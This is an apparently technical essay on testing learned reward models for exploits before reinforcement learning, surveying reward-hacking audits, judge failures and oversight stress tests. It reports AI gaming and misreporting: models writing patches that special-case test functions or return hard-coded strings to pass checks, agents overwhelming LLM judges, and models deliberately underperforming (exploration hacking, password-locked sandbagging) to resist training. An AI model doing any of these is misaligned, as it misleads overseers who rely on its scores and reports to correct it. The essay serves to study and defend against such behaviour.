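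That remedy is harder to apply to a learned reward model. An engineer can delete a file or block a website and then check that the agent can no longer reach it. If a reward model overrates flattery, the fault has no single location, and retraining may shift the model's errors elsewhere. Repairing a reward model after a search is therefore probably harder than results from coding environments suggest, although agents in those environments can use many more kinds of exploit than a policy that only writes text.

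There is also evidence that searches by weaker models can help. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a procedure that first moves the grader into a separate workspace, where agents can't tamper with it. Models such as GPT-5.6-Luna then strengthened the graders. On three sets of tasks, stronger agents that had played no part in the process cheated successfully less often. A red team weaker than the policy can thus reduce the number of exploits available to the policy. But a lower success rate for strong attackers is a different result from a weak attacker's search finding nothing, and the researchers could measure that rate only because they had stronger models to test with.

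### Two failures that ordinary checks missed

OpenAI has described two cases in which training rewarded an unwanted behavior and the company's checks did not stop it. Neither case involved an adversarial search of the reward signals, so they don't test how much it means when such a search finds nothing. They do show what a search would have had to look for.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company withdrew a GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

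Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model. The checks shared a bias with the reward. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a trial that measures their approval will not expose a model that has learned to be too agreeable. These testers noticed a problem because they did not rely on user ratings.

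The second account concerns a much milder fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increasing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins by the company's models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in their investigation.

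ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came mainly from a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Answers with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest. When OpenAI compared training answers to the same problems, the reward tended to be higher for those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause.

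A red team could easily have overlooked this even if it had attacked the reward directly. A single mention of a goblin in an answer does no harm, and OpenAI notes that it could even be charming. A grader that examines answers individually would have little reason to rate any of them poorly. The fault becomes visible only when someone counts the word across thousands of answers, and the word is rare until the policy has learned the habit.

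## How the attacker and the judge change what an audit reports

Few experiments have trained a policy against a reward model after a failed search for exploits, but audits of test suites have covered hundreds of tasks. A test suite is easier to audit because a computer can run a submitted program and compare its behaviour with a correct program's. These audits show how much the reported exploit rate depends on the attacker and on the rule for deciding which attacks succeeded.

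### Exploits confirmed by execution

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task has a reference fix and a set of tests that a proposed fix must pass.

The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It was told to propose up to three patches (code changes) that pass the tests without solving the problem. A patch counts as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix, and a task is hackable if it accepts at least one exploit.

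Rajan checks in two stages whether a patch behaves differently from the reference fix. The first compares the text of the two, ignoring spacing and comments, and discards any patch that matches. In the second, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to remove inputs whose results vary by chance, and then once on the patch. A patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the reference fix's on any remaining input.

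Some of the exploits were blatant. One was supposed to make the web framework Django handle a type of binary data called a memoryview, but returned the word "memoryview" whatever the data contained. Another checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour only for the two test functions.

The definition can also cover harmless patches, because a valid repair can differ from the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks were hackable. The number fell to eight when Rajan counted only patches that a human reader had labelled as hacks, and to four when the difference had to appear on an input from the bug report.

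### The same tests under a stronger attacker

Rajan then ran the same prompt three times on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times with the reference fix removed from the prompt.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks, out of 49 | Hackable on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, one run | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, each of three runs | 28, 29 and 28 (mean 57.8%) | 12, 11 and 9 (mean 21.8%) |
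| Sonnet 5.5, three runs pooled | 35 (71.4%) | not reported |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, each of three runs | 14, 18 and 15 (mean 32.0%) | 5, 7 and 3 (mean 10.2%) |

Sonnet 4 found no exploit in 38 of the tasks. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 tasks, and Sonnet 4 had hacked at most 11 of those, so at least 24 of the 38 tasks that had looked clean (63%) were hackable. Sonnet 4's chance of finding an exploit that Sonnet 5.5 could find, written $d$ earlier, was therefore at most 11/35, or 31%. Nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches to confirm that they were wrong, so some may be valid repairs. But the stricter count in the last column also more than doubles with the stronger attacker.

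A clean result from Sonnet 5.5 wasn't secure either. In its first run it cleared 21 tasks, and it hacked seven of those in a later run. The totals imply that it hacked 21 tasks in all three runs, eight in two and six in only one. Ecologists use Chao's estimator to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and it can give a rough minimum for the tasks that further runs would add. With $m$ runs, $f_1$ tasks hacked once and $f_2$ hacked twice, the estimate is

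$$\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{6^2}{2\cdot 8}=1.5$$

More runs with the same model and prompt would therefore probably add few tasks, whereas switching from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 added at least 24. Repeating a search makes the result depend less on luck, but it does little to uncover exploits that the attacker has almost no chance of finding.

Seeing part of the reference fix raised the average number of tasks Sonnet 5.5 hacked from about 16 to 28. A policy in training would not see the fix, so showing part of it to the attacker is the kind of extra advantage that Google DeepMind recommends giving a red team. Even with the excerpt, though, Sonnet 4 hacked fewer tasks than Sonnet 5.5 did without it.

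In another experiment, the right information did make up for a weaker model. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used KernelBench, a benchmark where models write fast programs for graphics chips. Gemini 3 Flash attacked a grader, and after each successful attack it patched the weakness and attacked again. The search ended after three failed attempts in a row.

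When Flash could not read the grader's code, its search ended in the second round. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 then beat the patched grader in 61% of 49 attacks, the same rate as before any patching. When Flash could read the code, its search continued until the eighth round, and neither Opus 4.7 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro could beat the resulting grader without hints. Both searches ended in failure, but that failure was a useful guide to how stronger attackers would do only when Flash could read the code. The result comes from one task, although the other KernelBench tasks in the study use the same grading code.

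On more varied tasks, access to the code did not close the gap. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* applied a similar procedure to 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench for up to 15 rounds. The weaker model could read each grader's code. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully on 17.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, down from 87.3%. When Opus 5 could read the code too, it cheated successfully on 71.6%.

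### No exploits in 61 science tasks

Rajan also ran a search that found nothing, using tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent based on Sonnet 5.5 had an hour for each task. It was told not to read the tests, but to work out how the grader probably behaved, build a substitute to practise on and try at least three families of attack. It scored zero on all 61 tasks that it finished. By the rule of three, that puts this agent's success rate on similar tasks below about 5%.

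A different method did reveal weaknesses. Rajan spoiled the correct outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, such as rescaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows or inserting invalid values, and then ran the real graders on the 780 spoiled outputs. Five of the 40 graders accepted an output that they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when every location in the table was invalid. Another accepted a map with all its values multiplied by 1.34.

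The agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on each. It had to look for a shortcut without knowing the correct answer, whereas the spoiled outputs were made by altering the correct answer. A policy that can barely do the task is in the same position as the agent. As it improves, it will write more answers that are nearly right, and a loose grader may start rewarding its errors. The agent's failure is therefore weaker evidence about what happens late in a training run than about what happens early in it.

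### When the "exploit" is a correct answer

A red team also has to decide which of its attacks worked, since a patch that passes the tests may be a correct fix. When Rajan left the reference fix out of the prompt, 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests (31%) matched it except for spacing and similar details. When the prompt included an excerpt of the fix, 6 of 141 did (4%). The model labelled one supposed exploit a "minimal true fix". Where a bug needs only a small repair, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, and the model may also have memorised some of these public fixes.

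An auditor who relied only on the tests would have counted all of these as exploits. In Sonnet 4's run, that would have raised the number of hackable tasks from 11 to 14. Overcounting makes the red team look better at finding exploits than it is, so developers who trust its record will be too reassured the next time it finds none.

Comparing an audit with other evidence may not expose the mistake. Rajan found that 134 models with published results passed the 14 tasks from the uncorrected count 14 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. That gap could be mistaken for confirmation that weak tests had inflated the models' scores, but random sets of tasks produced a gap at least that large 8% of the time, and removing the three false positives cut it to under eight points.

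The rule for confirming an exploit can change the result more than the attacker does. Rajan examined 1,344 patches that had passed the tests of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Of these, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Two models independently judged 47 of them to be wrong, or 3.5% of all the patches. A stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12 (0.9% of all the patches), found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan notes that TestJack, a separate audit with its own confirmation rule and a different sample, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark.

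The way auditors count tasks can also affect the share they report as hackable. Zhong and colleagues report 3,632 successful attacks on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by an overlapping team, reports the same number of attacks but on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). The whole difference in hackable tasks is in a group of benchmarks that share some tasks, so the two papers probably handle duplicates differently.

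### Judges that approve bad repairs

Judging whether a repair has worked is even harder. Rajan asked a model to write new tests that would block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (62%) rejected the reference fix. An LLM judge then decided whether each test blocked its exploit. Running the tests settled 61 of the judge's "yes" verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference fix, and in the other 16 it let the exploit through.

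In one version of the procedure, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were now safe, but execution confirmed only one. It helped to discard tests that rejected the reference fix before showing the rest to the judge, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases. A developer who trusted these verdicts would have trained on tasks that still had known exploits.

A weak judge does less harm if it only guides the search. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade chatbots to answer harmful requests. One judge gave the attacker feedback during the search, and a separate judge later scored all 25 attempts. Changing the first judge hardly affected whether any of the 25 succeeded, although better judges were better at picking out the most promising attempt. A red team can therefore use a cheaper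 judge to guide its search if it checks every attempt properly afterwards.

That later check has to resist the exploits it is meant to detect. *Gaia2 (2026)*, a benchmark for AI assistants, describes a training run in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its actions. The strings overwhelmed the LLM judge inside the grader, which then approved wrong results. Adding a check on output style solved the problem.

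### Judging exploits without a reference answer

Rajan's method needs a reference fix and inputs for comparing the patch with that fix. A learned reward model often scores answers that have neither. Two good answers to "How should I ask for a pay rise?" may not share a single sentence, so a difference from a reference answer doesn't indicate a problem. People also can't run advice on ten inputs to see whether it works.

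Even for code, execution doesn't always show whether an answer is correct. Rajan checked 873 patches from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an openly available coding agent. All had passed their tests, but 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference fix on an input from the bug report. Deciding whether each difference was an error required judgement. One model judged 60 of the patches wrong. A second model, which did not see those verdicts, judged 56 of the same patches and 32 others wrong. The estimated share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

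Execution narrowed 873 patches to 169 before the models judged them. A red team testing a reward model often has no such filter, so a model has to judge every high-scoring answer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 such answers are exploits, and the judge catches 60% of the exploits but also flags 5% of the good answers. It will flag 60 exploits and 495 good answers, so only 11% of its flags will be correct. People could review all 555 flagged answers, but they wouldn't see the 40 exploits that the judge missed.

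Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building tasks in which they know the right answer or have planted the exploit, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026). However, the results may not carry over to reward models whose scores nobody can check exactly.

### Predicting a stronger attacker from weaker ones

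If a red team can't match the policy, it might test several weaker attackers and extrapolate. Panfilov and colleagues did this for attacks on chatbots, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converted the scores to a scale called the logit, $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Their median curve is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

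where $\delta$ is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. An attacker that matches its target succeeds on 31% of requests. The rate is 72% for an attacker one unit ahead and 7% for one a unit behind.

The same slope gives a rough idea of how weak a failed search might be as evidence about a stronger attacker. The agent's failure on 61 science tasks is compatible with a success rate of up to about 5%. If the curve applied there, an attacker one unit stronger, which might mean an exam score of 92% instead of 80%, could succeed on up to 23% of the tasks.

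There are good reasons not to rely on that number. The curve is based on the assumptions that attackers keep using the same four methods of persuasion and that an exam score measures their skill at attacking. It describes chatbots that have learned to refuse requests. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than it predicts, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that the curve may not hold for a weak model trained specifically to attack.

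A policy in training is close to that exception, because every update adapts it to one grader. The small policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained would have ranked among the weakest attackers on an exam. Its exam score might have barely changed during the run, while its success against the reward model rose sharply.

There may be no single measure of attacking strength. Roth and colleagues compared four models and found that GLM-5.2 used planted shortcuts most often but cheated least often on a benchmark of impossible programming tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments (2026)* likewise found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict its rate in another. Both studies measured how readily models cheat, not how well they can, but a policy's exploits depend on readiness as well as ability.

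Zhong and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument. An attacker and a policy from the same generation of models have learned from similar data and should produce similar exploits, so the attacker is unlikely to miss those the policy would find. This is plausible at the start of training, but becomes less so as the policy learns from millions of scores that the attacker never sees.

### Predicting a longer search from a shorter one

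A red team may instead want to know what a much larger number of attempts would find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt shows some unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest in a large one. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

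$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

and estimates the constants $C$ and $\alpha$ from the ten highest probabilities in the small set.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. That tenfold increase in prompts divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4, and the formula divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have about a one-in-460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A red team that tried each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found no exploits.

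The forecasts were fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Forecasting which of two attackers would do better was harder. Given a fixed budget, their method chose the better of two attack-writing models in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

The method requires good estimates of very small probabilities, which can take thousands of samples per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. It corrects for the alteration by giving each answer $x$ a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the answer's probability under the original model and $q$ its probability under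 the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain flattering answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, this sampling technique can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues need the model's weights and examples of the behaviour to build the altered copy. Developers have the weights of their own policy, so before training starts they could estimate how often it flatters users. They couldn't do the same for a kind of exploit nobody has thought of, because they would have no examples to steer the copy towards.

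The approach also depends on a judge, whose rare errors add up in a large search. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but after 10,000 samples per request, the judge had flagged at least one harmful answer for 74%. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests over that many samples. This judge probably did better, since it flagged an answer for only 18% of requests with another model, Olmo-3-7B. A red team that plans to take a hundred times as many samples still needs a judge with a much lower error rate.

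Both methods assume a fixed model, and Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. The assumption about prompts is easier to meet in training than in deployment, because developers choose the training prompts, but the model is not fixed, because training changes the policy. If each update multiplies the odds of an exploit by $e^{0.1}$, as in the earlier example, a prompt with a one-in-60 chance of an exploit has about a 72% chance after 50 updates. Updates also favour the highest-scoring exploits, which may not have been the most common at the start, so the forecast may single out the wrong prompts.

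### Abrupt changes

Extrapolation also assumes that exploits become more common smoothly and predictably. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives reason to doubt this. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In five cases, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

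In one simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller models learned to merge smoothly. Above a certain size, models learned to stop the joining cars, which let the more numerous cars already on the motorway go faster. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen no hint of this. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every case of reward hacking.

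These were small agents with hand-written rewards, so the results don't show how often language models change this abruptly. The sudden changes also came from comparing models of different sizes, whereas a policy normally stays the same size throughout training. When Pan and colleagues instead varied the length of training in the Atari game, the true reward at first rose with the score, then fell as the score kept rising.

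## Using the training process itself as the red team

A red team can avoid extrapolating from weaker attackers by using the policy itself. Developers copy the model they are about to train, reward the copy for bad answers that score well, and see what it learns. The copy has the policy's abilities, learns by the same algorithm and gets its scores from the same reward model. If it finds no exploit, the reason can't be that the attacker was less capable than the policy at the start of the run. But the copy may not have tried, or it may have found exploits that nobody recognised.

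### Looking for models that fool the grader

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed this kind of test in 2023 and called it meta-level adversarial evaluation. It looks for models that make an oversight process fail, whereas most red-teaming looks for inputs that make a model fail. The oversight process is whatever assigns the rewards in training. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had in mind people who check a model's work with help from AI, and they don't think the learned reward model itself has to be robust, but developers can apply the same test to a reward model.

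The test is meant to establish what they call local adequacy. An oversight process is locally adequate for a particular model in a particular setting if it can identify when that model's actions there would have harmful consequences, whenever the model itself knows that they would. The standard set out earlier is also specific to one model and setting, but local adequacy is narrower in one respect, because it doesn't cover exploits that a policy finds without recognising them as exploits. Tiwari and colleagues' small policy probably found its exploit this way, and a reward model has to withstand such exploits too.

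To run the test, developers train a copy to do as badly as possible according to a better check, while keeping its average score about as high as ordinary training would achieve. If $r$ is the score under test and $r^*$ is the verdict of the better check, a simple reward for the copy is

$$\alpha r - (1-\alpha) r^*$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, this is ordinary training. As $\alpha$ falls, training trades more of the copy's score for worse answers. Developers train copies at several values and look for the worst one that could still pass for an ordinary policy. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest, for example, that the copy's average score should beat the tenth percentile of scores from normal training, and that none of its answers should score much lower than any answer from a normal policy.

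Suppose ordinary training produces a policy with an average score of 8 and an average quality of 8. If one of the copies reaches a score of 7.9 with a quality of 2, the reward model barely distinguishes a good policy from a terrible one. The reward model passes if every copy with a quality below 6 scores less than 5.

Training a policy normally and checking its quality afterwards is a weaker test. Many policies may earn nearly the same score, and a normal run produces only one of them. That policy might be good by luck, or because the model behaves well wherever it expects a check.

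### Four sources of ground truth

All of this depends on $r^*$. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe four ways to get it, and each has a counterpart for reward models.

- Developers can pay for a costlier check than they could afford during training. If the reward model learned from comparisons that took a minute each, an expert might spend an hour on each of a few hundred answers.
- They can choose a bad outcome that is easy to verify. For example, they could reward the copy for summaries that give the wrong year for an event and still score well. A short program can check the year.
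- They can give the overseer less information than the evaluator. A reward model might score solutions to mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers, while the evaluator has them. For forecasts, the overseer might see only what people knew before a certain date.
- They can train two copies to contradict each other while both score well. If one says that a treatment works and the other says that it doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody needs to know which.

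The last method needs no ground truth, but it can miss an error that the reward model causes in every policy. If only answers that recommend the treatment score well, the two copies can't contradict each other, even if the treatment is useless. Shlegeris and Greenblatt therefore recommend combining the method with tests that have ground truth.

The third method has since worked on a task with no answer key. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) found that a strong model could write research proposals that a weak grader rated near the top but a better-informed grader rated poorly.

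### An experiment with a word game

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) tested the proposal on a simplified version of the game CodeNames. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. The policy gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed before the bad one, which a computer can calculate exactly.

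The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models on scores from simulated overseers with known flaws. A negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words, so it overrates clues that resemble those two. A biased overseer considers all four but halves a clue's similarity to two of them. In some runs, the researchers added an incentive to fool the overseer; this incentive disappeared whenever the overseer agreed with a flawless one. They also replaced the trained policy with a best-of-N search, which draws N random clues and keeps the one with the highest reward.

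The table gives average results under the basic protocol, in which the overseer simply estimates the score.

| Attacker and overseer | True score, no incentive | True score, with incentive | Overseer's score, no incentive | Overseer's score, with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, flawless overseer | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Trained policy, negligent overseer | 2.78 | 1.73 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
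| Trained policy, biased overseer | 2.69 | 1.46 | 4.26 | 3.94 |
| Search, negligent overseer | 2.16 | 1.12 | 4.16 | 3.83 |

With the negligent overseer, the incentive cut the true score by more than a third, but the overseer's score fell by only 5%, so anyone watching the overseer's score would have noticed little of the decline.

Ordinary training exploited the flaw somewhat even without the incentive, and the policy scored 0.51 points below the one trained with the flawless overseer. With the incentive, it scored 1.56 points below, about three times the loss. The incentive made the flaw much easier to see, but a developer who took 1.56 as a forecast for the planned run would have overestimated the loss.

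The search did more damage than the trained policy, even though the table uses the search strength whose true scores came closest to those of the trained models. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* suggests that the search may have been fitting noise in the program that guesses the words. So a trained copy is not necessarily the strongest attacker available. This matters less for the standard, which covers only what the planned run would reach, but the search needs no training and would add little work to any test.

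The result also depended on the length of training. With the incentive, the true score at first rose along with the overseer's, then later began to fall. Early on, the policy was probably still learning to play the game, which raised both scores. A red team that stopped then would have reported no problem with the policy. Even the full runs had not completely converged.

The experiment shows that the incentive can expose a flaw when a perfect check is available. But the researchers built the flaws themselves, and each result for a trained policy comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

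### A design for a real run

Suppose a developer plans 400 updates of 512 answers each, about the size of DeepSeek-R1's preference stage. A red team could proceed as follows.

1. Copy the policy at the start, and again after 100, 200 and 300 updates. The later copies can attack with abilities that the policy has gained during the run.
2. Remove the KL penalty, so that the copies can move further from the starting model than the policy will.
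3. Train each copy for 800 updates, twice the length of the planned run.
4. Repeat each test with three random seeds, the numbers that determine which answers a model happens to sample.
5. Reward the copies for exploits as well as for high scores.
6. Train two more copies against a version of the reward model with a planted flaw, such as a bonus for flattering phrases. If they don't find it, the method is too weak.
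7. Train ten plain copies exactly as planned, with the KL penalty and without the added incentive.

For the fifth step, one suitable reward is

$$r + \lambda\,(r - r^*)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the incentive. The second term is zero when the reward model and the better check agree, as in the CodeNames experiment. The red team first has to put $r$ and $r^*$ on a common scale.

Let $\lambda$ be 1, and suppose an honest answer has an $r$ and an $r^*$ of 2. A flattering answer has an $r$ of 2.5 and an $r^*$ of 1, and a dangerous one has an $r$ of 2.2 and an $r^*$ of −2. The copy's rewards are 2 for the honest answer, 4 for the flattering one and 6.4 for the dangerous one, so the copy learns to give the dangerous answer, while the real policy would learn to flatter. The standard allows this substitute, but developers have to repeat the test after repairing the flaw because the flattery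 may remain.

The plain copies in the seventh step are there because the other copies aim at different answers from the policy. They are rehearsals, and the real run is simply one more attempt under the same conditions. If none of ten rehearsals reaches an exploit, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the real run will is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

This limit needs few assumptions beyond a reliable check, but it is loose. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 clean rehearsals. The copies with the incentive can't provide such a limit, but each is much more likely to reveal a flaw.

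If the planted flaw turns up but none of the copies finds an exploit that the better check can detect, the planned run probably won't find such an exploit either. The copies had the policy's own abilities, more freedom and time than the policy will have, and extra reward for exploits. The planned run might still find one because a copy trained without a KL penalty may drift quickly towards strange text and miss a mild exploit close to the starting model. The rehearsals cover that region better.

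### The price of a clean result

The whole design takes 15,200 updates.

| Copies | Updates each | Cost relative to the planned run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from the start, with the incentive | 800 | 6 times |
| 9 from the later checkpoints, with the incentive | 800 | 18 times |
| 2 with a planted flaw | 800 | 4 times |
| 10 plain rehearsals | 400 | 10 times |

A large company could afford a test that needs 38 times as many updates as the run it protects if that run is short, as preference training often is. For a 400-update stage, the test would need about 15,200 updates, roughly one and a half times the 10,400 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The company could not afford 38 times the training of R1-Zero. Even the first row's six-fold multiple would have cost about $16 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on which Xiaomi spent $2.6 million for reinforcement learning.

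Shlegeris and Greenblatt allow for a test that takes a lot of compute. In one sketch, the developers train normally many times to learn what scores to expect, and the red team may then use as much training as they did. A copy that finds an exploit can stop at once, but a clean result always requires the full run. Shortening the run is risky because a failure can come late. A rehearsal of 200 updates would have missed the collapse in *Stop Summation*, which came at update 270.

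The better check adds to the cost. Each copy in the first row generates about 410,000 answers. If an expert charged $5 to read each answer, checking a single copy would cost about $2 million. In practice, $r^*$ has to be another model, with people reading a sample of the answers at the end.

The copy then earns a bonus for good answers that $r^*$ underrates, but people can discard those false alarms when they read the sample. As with Adv-RM, exploits that $r^*$ also overrates are harder to catch because they may never appear in the sample.

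### Different seeds, different exploits

Two training runs with the same settings can end very differently. When Li and colleagues trained against an LLM judge, five of ten runs collapsed on one dataset and three of ten on another. At those rates, a single rehearsal would miss the collapse half the time on the first dataset and 70% of the time on the second. A red team would need four rehearsals on the first and seven on the second to have at least a 90% chance of seeing a collapse.

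More seeds help only with this kind of luck. Suppose the better check can't recognise 10% of the exploits that the real run might reach, and each copy has a 50% chance of finding any of the others. The chance that $k$ copies all miss the exploit is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^k$$

Four copies lower it to 0.16, but adding more can't lower it below 0.1. After the first few copies, money is better spent on the check.

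Variation between seeds is also a problem after a repair. Developers may fix the three exploits that three copies found, but a copy trained with a fourth seed might have found another.

The choice of model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a dataset of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily. A red team that saved money by training a small model from another family could therefore get a clean result that is weak evidence about the policy. Planting a flaw guards against this, provided the flaw is about as hard to find as a real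 one.

### A copy that holds back

A copy with the policy's abilities is a strong attacker only if it uses them. If it never writes an exploit, training has nothing to reinforce. This can happen by chance when an exploit is very rare, or it could happen because the model deliberately avoids certain answers to influence what it learns, which researchers call exploration hacking. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think this problem deserves serious work and tell developers to rule it out before relying on the test.

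Researchers study the problem by training models to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the question and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

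A red team usually has no demonstrations of the exploit it is looking for, so the results for reinforcement learning are more relevant. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the locked model's hidden ability in programming and in criticising code by rewarding correct answers. They had much less success in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated almost never solved a problem. When the locked model produced only random tokens, rewarding correct answers recovered none of its ability.

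Those models had not learned to resist training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model to do so. On a benchmark for writing fast graphics-chip programs, a model that was only instructed to underperform returned to normal within 100 updates, while one trained to underperform stayed well below its real ability for more than 500.

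On four-way multiple-choice questions, training raised the accuracy of a model that picked answers at random from 25% to over 50%, because its choices varied and some were right. A model that always picked the shortest answer did not improve, because identical answers get identical scores and GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

This is fairly good news for tests of reward models. Jang and colleagues found that finer-grained scores made it harder for a model to hold back, and a reward model gives nearly every distinct answer a slightly different score. Greenblatt and colleagues found that continuous rewards only sped up training somewhat and didn't change the overall results. A red team should still check how much the answers vary within each group, because if a copy gives nearly identical answers, its failure is poor evidence.

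There is also little sign that current models would hold back unprompted. Jang and colleagues told several leading models of the time, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that they were in training, but gave them no further encouragement. The models rarely underperformed to avoid being changed. But in a second test, where models had to discover their situation by reading files, an LLM judge classed 18% of the trials as exploration hacking even at the lowest level of information, which is too many to ignore. Jang and colleagues add that many models reasoned about the training without acting on it. Holding back for a whole training run would take much more consistency than holding back in one answer.

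### How much demonstrations can fix

Redwood Research has published two replies to the worry that a model might hold back. One, *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, argues that a model can avoid high-scoring answers most easily when it already knows which answers those are and they look quite different from its others. When it doesn't know, it is likely to write some high-scoring ones by accident, and training will reinforce them.

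By this argument, a copy can more easily conceal flattery, which it has read about, than a quirk of this particular reward model that nobody has described. People can test for the known biases by hand, so hand testing and training together cover more than either would alone. The argument is weaker for strategies that a policy could work out by reasoning, and Redwood Research lists red-teaming by a model among the cases where the model can easily hold back. It remains highly uncertain how difficult the problem will be.

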